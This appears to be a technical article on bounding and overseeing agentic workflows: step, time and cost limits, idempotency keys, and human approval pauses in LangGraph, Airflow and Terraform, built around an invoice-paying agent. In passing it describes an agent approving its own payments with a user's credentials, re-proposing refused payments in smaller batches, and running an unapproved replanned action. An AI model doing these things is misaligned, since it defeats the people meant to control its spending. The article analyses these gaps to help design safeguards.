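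The code supports the second description. In Airflow 2, the function that calculates the total number of copies multiplies the lengths of the lists and returns the product without checking it against a maximum. A reviewer should therefore treat the limit as applying to each list. Mistakenly comparing 300 invoices with 300 orders would be allowed, even though it makes 90,000 copies. Joining lists end to end with Airflow's `concat` function has a similar effect, since ten lists of 1,000 items are each under the limit but produce 10,000 copies.

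A further gap appears when one mapped task feeds another. GitHub's *Handle db isolation for mapped operators and task groups*, a proposed change to Airflow 2, shows the function that records list lengths for later tasks. If the task that produced the results is itself mapped, the function returns before recording anything. For example, if 90,000 comparisons each return a result, a task that maps over those results should also get 90,000 copies.

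Grouping the items also bypasses the `max_map_length` limit. If fetch returns 5,000 invoices as 50 groups of 100, Airflow accepts the list because its length is 50.

Another group of settings restricts how many tasks run *at once*. The rest wait their turn, so these settings don't reduce the total:

| Airflow setting | What it counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `max_active_tis_per_dag` | Running copies of one task, in all runs of the Dag together | Not set | Other copies wait |
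| `max_active_tasks_per_dag` | Running tasks in all runs of the Dag together | 16 | Other tasks wait |
| `parallelism` | Running tasks per scheduler | 32 | Other tasks wait |
| `max_active_runs_per_dag` | Runs of one Dag in progress | 16 | Airflow starts no new run |

(The defaults are those of version 2.11.)

A cap of 16 concurrent tasks would still let a million tasks run. If each took ten seconds, they would all finish in a little over seven days.

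Concurrency caps still improve safety by slowing a mistake down. Suppose the programmer gives each invoice its own copy of pay and each payment takes ten seconds. With 16 copies running at a time, 300 payments take just over three minutes. With one at a time they take 50 minutes, which gives somebody a chance to notice a wrong account number and stop the run.

Airflow can also limit repetition across scheduled runs. The experimental setting `max_consecutive_failed_dag_runs_per_dag`, which is off by default, pauses a Dag after a given number of failed runs in a row. It wouldn't stop an hourly Dag from repeatedly checking an invoice that is still missing information, because each run succeeds.

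### Time

In the same edition of the configuration, Airflow tasks have no time limit and no retries unless somebody sets them. A check that waits indefinitely for a reply from the bank therefore holds one of the 16 places until a person stops it, and 16 such checks block the whole Dag.

With a time limit, a reviewer can calculate the longest possible wait. If each check may take up to ten minutes and Airflow may retry it twice, 300 checks need at most 300 × 3 × 10 = 9,000 minutes of running time. Shared among 16 places, that is about 9.4 hours, plus the waits between attempts, which are five minutes each by default. A reviewer might find this too long for a payment run and shorten the limit, but that would stop some slow checks that would have succeeded.

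LangGraph now offers two kinds of time limit for a node. One limits the node's total running time and suits a call to an outside service. The other limits how long the node can go without output and suits a model writing a long answer, because a slow answer can continue as long as text keeps arriving. Neither limits how many times the graph runs the node.

### Tokens and money

LangChain presents the recursion limit as a way to avoid unnecessary costs, but steps are a poor measure of cost when a model rereads its whole conversation on every call. Suppose each round of an agent's loop adds 2,000 tokens. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and so on. Ten calls read 110,000 tokens in total, and 100 calls read 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. A company that wants to limit cost needs a budget in tokens or money, and a program that adds up the spending and refuses further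 calls once the budget is spent.

If many copies run together, it matters when that program adds up their costs. Suppose the budget is $5 and a super-step has 300 checks, each costing up to five cents. If the program records a cost only after a check has finished, all 300 may start while the recorded total is still zero, and the run can cost $15. To prevent this, the program can reserve each check's maximum price before starting it, so that it starts 100 checks and refuses the rest. This requires a maximum price per call, which the programmer can set by capping the length of the model's input and output.

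A budget for running the agent also doesn't limit the money the agent pays out. The invoice agent could spend only a few dollars on model calls while paying a $50,000 batch several times. To limit payments, the company needs a separate cap on total payments under each approval. If the cap equals the approved amount and counts every call, it blocks a second payment, even when that payment is a legitimate retry after a real failure. If the program subtracts failed payments from the total, it relies on confirm to recognise them, and a slow bank response can again make it treat a payment as failed when it hasn't.

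### After the limit

A limit stops later steps but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If the invoice agent reaches its limit after 11 payment calls, LangGraph raises an error but doesn't return any money that has left the account. With one copy of the pay step per invoice, a run that stops partway may have paid 180 suppliers and not the other 120.

Airflow's limit on list length is safer in this respect than limits on steps, time and spending, because it applies before any copy starts. The others normally take effect in the middle of the work, so for each of them a reviewer should ask what state the run would be in if it stopped at the worst moment.

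Restarting the stopped run can make things worse. LangGraph saves its progress only between super-steps, so after an interrupt or a retry it reruns the affected node from the beginning and repeats anything the node had already done to the outside world. If the pay node called the bank just before failing, it calls the bank again. LangChain advises programmers to write nodes so that repetition is harmless, for example by checking for an existing payment first or by using an *idempotency key*, a label that the program sends with a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the bank returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again.

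For the invoice agent, an idempotency key protects against duplicate payments better than any limit on steps. If the programmer derives the key from the approved batch and the bank honours it, 11 calls or 5,002 calls can produce at most one payment. The key has to stay the same across retries, because if pay generates a new one each time it runs, the bank treats each call as a new payment. Before the run, a reviewer can check how the code derives the key, but has to rely on the bank to honour it.

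Some steps have a second step that reverses them, such as cancelling a transfer that hasn't yet gone out. LangGraph lets a programmer attach an error handler to a node. The handler runs when the node has failed and used up its retries, and it can send the run to such a reversing step. But the recursion limit stops the whole run and is not a failure of any one node, so the programmer shouldn't count on a node's handler to clean up when the run reaches that limit.

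A run can also leave the loop before it reaches the limit. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* suggests this for cases when an error is not a useful result. LangGraph can give a node the number of steps remaining in a value called `RemainingSteps`, and a router can use it to choose a different path when few are left. A search agent could then return what it had found so far.

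For the invoice agent, the router after confirm should return to pay only if enough steps remain for both the payment and another confirm. Otherwise it should end the run and report which batch is unpaid. Under a limit of 25 steps, the router would skip the eleventh payment call, because the run would reach the limit before confirming it.

If an early finish returns a normal result instead of an error, the software that receives it may treat a partial answer as a full one. For example, if the agent checks 180 of 300 invoices and returns "no problems found", a person may approve all 300. The result should therefore state how many invoices the agent didn't reach, and the approve step should refuse a batch that contains any of them. An early exit also adds an arrow to the graph, from the confirm or route step, so the reviewer has to include it when checking the paths to the pay step.

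## A second review once the shape of the run is known

Limits cap the worst case, but a reviewer still can't know before the run whether 3 or 300 invoices will arrive or who will send them. The list of invoices exists only once fetch has finished. Similarly, a branch is known once the router has chosen it, and a new plan can be read once the agent has written it. In a second review, the run pauses at that point, shows a person what it has found or would do next, and continues only if the person approves.

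The approve step in the invoice agent is a review of this kind. Checking the template can establish that every run reaches approve before its first payment, but not that the pause works, or that the approver sees what the run will do and reads it carefully.

### Pausing and resuming in LangGraph

A LangGraph node pauses the run by calling a function named `interrupt`. The approve step might look like this, followed by a router that leads to pay or END:

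```
def approve(state):
    notify_finance(state["batch"])
    answer = interrupt({"batch": state["batch"]})
    return {"approved": answer}
```

LangChain describes what happens next:

1. The node sends its message to the finance team and reaches `interrupt`, which stops the node by raising a special exception.
2. LangGraph catches the exception and saves the state with a *checkpointer*, a component that usually writes to a database. It passes the batch to the software that started the run.
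3. The run waits, with no time limit, until that software calls the graph again with `Command(resume=True)` and the same *thread ID*, the label of the saved state. A different ID would start a new run with an empty state.
4. LangGraph runs approve again from its first line, so the finance team gets a second message. This time `interrupt` returns the person's answer instead of pausing, and the node finishes.

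A second message is only a nuisance, but if the node had created a draft transfer at the bank before pausing, there would be two drafts. An idempotency key would prevent the second draft, as would creating the draft after the interrupt or in a separate node. If approve belongs to a subgraph that another node calls as a function, that outer node also restarts from its first line.

Two ordinary coding habits can disable the approval. The first is writing a `try` block that catches every error. Because the pause is an exception, the block catches it too, and the node continues without an answer. The second is accepting any answer, since LangGraph doesn't check answers by default. If the company's form returns the text "no", Python treats it as true, like any non-empty text, and a router that tests `if state["approved"]` goes to pay. Since version 1.2.12, a programmer can attach a schema, such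 as a Pydantic model, and LangGraph rejects answers that don't fit it. If the schema is a plain JSON Schema dictionary, LangGraph passes it to the form but doesn't enforce it.

### Approving one plan and running another

Restarting the node causes a worse problem when a model writes the thing that the person approves. Suppose a programmer takes the script in which a model decides what should happen next and adds a pause:

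```
def replan(state):
    plan = ask_model("What should happen next?", state["results"])
    if interrupt({"plan": plan}) is True:
        run(plan)
```

After the person approves the plan, LangGraph restarts the node, which calls the model again. The model may write a different plan, which the node then runs without showing it to anybody. To avoid this, the programmer can have one node write the plan into the state and a later node display and run the stored copy. LangGraph also offers *tasks*, wrappers that save the result of an operation so that a resumed node can reuse it.

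Lists can go wrong in a similar way. If one node calls `interrupt` several times, LangGraph matches answers to calls by their order. Suppose `approve` reads the list of unpaid invoices and asks about each in turn, and the person approves the first, INV-7. If a new invoice is at the top of the list when the node restarts, it receives the approval meant for INV-7. Asking in a loop is also wasteful, because each answer replays all the earlier rounds. With 300 invoices, that adds up to 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 replayed rounds.

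### What can change during the pause

A reviewer may take a weekend to answer, and programmers can add nodes and change edges while the run is paused. LangChain explains that "Resumed runs use saved state and the graph you compile now", so the run will follow the new edges. It fails only if the node it is about to enter has been removed or renamed. LangChain calls the permitted changes safe, meaning that the run can resume, but the approval may no longer fit the changed graph.

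Suppose the finance team sees a batch on Friday. On Saturday a programmer adds the convert step between approve and pay, and on Monday somebody approves the batch. The run now converts the amounts before paying them, although nobody saw the converted amounts. Renaming a field in the state also causes problems, because LangGraph drops the saved value. If the field held the approved total, the pay step no longer has that total to compare against.

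Facts outside the graph can also change. A colleague may have paid one of the invoices by hand, or a supplier may have changed its bank account. LangChain advises reading such information again after a long pause. But the person never saw the new values, so the pay step should compare them with the approved ones and return to the approve step if they differ.

For an approval to bind what runs, the company has to record what the person approved. A program can do this with a *fingerprint*, or hash, a short code computed from the approved material that changes if the material does. For the invoice agent it should cover:

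- the nodes and arrows, including the destinations of every router
- the code of the nodes that can still run, since a change there leaves the drawing the same
- the prompts, models, tools and limits
- the invoices, accounts and amounts in the batch

Before each payment, a program recomputes the fingerprint and blocks the payment if the fingerprint has changed. This comparison is better placed in the service that holds the bank credential than in pay, because a new version of pay could leave it out. With a strict fingerprint, correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would send every paused batch back for approval, but the company could avoid most of this by letting paused runs finish on the version they started with.

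### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud servers and other infrastructure, already binds approvals to plans in much this way. It compares a written configuration with its record of what exists, called the *state*, and prints a plan of what it will create, change or destroy. Some values, such as an ID that the cloud provider assigns, don't exist yet. According to HashiCorp's *References to Named Values*, Terraform shows these as "(known after apply)", and any value calculated from an unknown one is also unknown.

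HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* describes a server that takes its name from a random generator. The plan shows that the name will have two parts joined by a hyphen, but the name itself, apt-zebra, appears only when Terraform applies the plan.

According to HashiCorp's *for_each reference*, the label of every copy, and therefore the number of copies, must be known before Terraform changes anything. Terraform stops with an error if the labels depend on something it hasn't created yet, so a single Terraform plan couldn't contain the invoice agent's fan-out. The error message suggests applying part of the configuration first to produce the list, then planning the rest. The user gets a second plan to review once the length of the list is known.

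The plan a person approves is also precise. The software that handles each kind of object plans it before the approval and again during the changes, when the earlier results are available. Terraform's documentation for the developers of this software requires every value known in the approved plan to be identical in the final one. An unknown value may become anything of the right type, so a reviewer may know only that a field will contain some text. However, for historical reasons, Terraform doesn't raise errors for some violations by software built with its original development kit.

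A saved plan limits Terraform to the changes it lists, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if certain things have changed since. If the versions of outside components differ, Terraform shows the error that Satish B (2026) quotes in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply*. Terraform also checks the state. In a reply to kansberry in *Question on "Error"*, apparentlymart explains that each new version of the state has a higher serial number, and that the saved plan contains the number it was based on. If the numbers don't match, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

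These checks cover only Terraform's own records, so the serial number stays the same if somebody changes a server by hand. Terraform also doesn't ask for approval when it applies a saved plan, so the company has to control who can run the command.

The invoice agent could show a plan of this kind after its checks:

```
3 payments, 0 refunds, total $4,310
INV-7   $1,200   account on file   bank reference (known after payment)
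INV-8   $2,650   account on file   bank reference (known after payment)
INV-9     $460   account on file   bank reference (known after payment)
```

Everything that could cost the company money is fixed, and the only unknown is a reference number.

### Airflow's approval tasks

Airflow has had ready-made approval steps since version 3.1. According to Apache Airflow's *HITLOperator (Human-in-the-loop)*, a programmer can restrict an approval to named users and include results from earlier tasks in its text. Since version 3.3, a waiting task doesn't take up a slot for running tasks. Another version of the step lets a person choose which branch runs next.

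The person sees only what the programmer put into the text. If that text shows the total from one task while `pay` reads its list from another, the approved total has no effect on the payment.

A reviewer should also check the default answer, which Airflow uses if nobody responds in time. Airflow's example defaults to "Reject" after five minutes. If the default were "Approve", a batch would go out without anyone approving it.

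A rejection doesn't always stop the payment either. In Apache Airflow's published source code, a rejected approval task still counts as successful, and Airflow skips only the tasks directly after it. If a task named *prepare* comes between *approve* and *pay*, and *pay* has the trigger rule `none_failed`, Airflow skips *prepare* after a rejection but still runs *pay*, because that rule allows skipped tasks. The setting `ignore_downstream_trigger_rules` prevents this by skipping every later task. A programmer can also make a rejection fail the task, but the Airflow project discourages this because it confuses a person's decision with a technical failure.

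Programs can submit answers through Airflow's web API. The documentation suggests that an AI agent testing a Dag could ask a person and pass on the reply. In production, an agent that holds an authorised user's credentials could approve its own payments.

### Where to pause the invoice agent

The invoice agent could pause in three places. The last one assumes that the programmer makes a copy of pay for each invoice:

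| Pause | What the person sees | Decisions for 3 invoices | Decisions for 300 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fetch | The invoices as they arrived | 1 | 1 |
| After all the checks | The check results and the batch to pay | 1 | 1 |
| Before each payment | One invoice and its check result | 3 | 300 |

If the run pauses after fetch, a person can see how many checks it will start. If three invoices usually arrive and today there are 300, the person can stop the run before it spends money on model calls. But the person doesn't yet know which invoices match their orders, so this approval shouldn't cover payments.

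After the checks, the person can see every amount and account. They make one decision whether the batch has three invoices or 300, but at 20 seconds per row, a careful reader needs one minute for three and 100 minutes for 300. Anyone who approves the larger batch in a minute has read very little of it. This pause also comes too late to stop the messages that request_info sends to suppliers.

Asking before each payment takes at least as much reading, but the person can refuse one invoice without holding up the others. If every retry needs a new approval and the agent may try each payment four times, the worst case is 12 decisions for three invoices and 1,200 for 300. In LangGraph, the copies of pay can all pause together, and the software returns each answer with the ID of its interrupt, which avoids the mix-up between invoices described above.

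A mixture of batch and individual approval is probably best. A fixed rule can batch the invoices that match their orders and use accounts on file, and a person can review the rest one at a time. If 15 of the 300 are exceptions, the person makes 16 decisions, one for the batch and one for each exception. Much of the review then depends on the rule, but the rule is a few lines of code that somebody can check before the run.

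### How well people review

The case for a second review depends on people noticing bad plans and bad actions, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an LLM agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how far people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors during the run, but it did not help them judge when to trust the result, apparently because wrong plans could look plausible. Some people made good plans worse, and taking part also increased mental effort and reduced confidence.

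Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested reviews of single actions. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second had a model do the reviewing, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

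The standing rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approving every action and 14.5 points lower than with the model. They didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the run. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group.

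Those 140 rules imply a group of 35 people, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total and let about 60% of them through. By the same arithmetic, people who judged every action still let roughly 40% through. That is a poor result for the most careful of the three arrangements, although the participants had nothing real at stake and an accountant reading invoices may do better. A firm rule, such as never paying an account that isn't on file, doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

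Studies of software developers suggest why people approve too much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. The paper counts only reported cases, so it can't show how often approval prevented harm.

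*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and deadlines, so a system that learned from them what to allow might be learning from the reviewer's tiredness. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried a different approach, and the interviewee was unsure whether it still respected the boundary. For the invoice agent, a refusal should therefore end the run or go to a person. If the refusal went back to a model with access to the pay step, the model could propose the same payments in smaller batches.

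The usual remedy is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites the AI company Anthropic's own figure that its coding agent, Claude Code, showed 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act freely inside a *sandbox*, a closed environment with restricted access to files and networks. The figure measures how often the agent asked, not how many mistakes it made. Some products instead ask for a single approval of the whole plan, which brings back the problem that He and colleagues found with plausible plans.

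*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows that reserves its approval questions for the actions that matter most. Its agents read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off routine prompts, and before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where a change could loosen the agents' own permissions. The paper does not measure how well people answer these questions.

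Some people also supervise by watching the run. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching can work while an agent spends an hour editing code that a person can restore. A bank transfer may go through before anyone can interrupt it, so the invoice agent needs its pause before the payment call.
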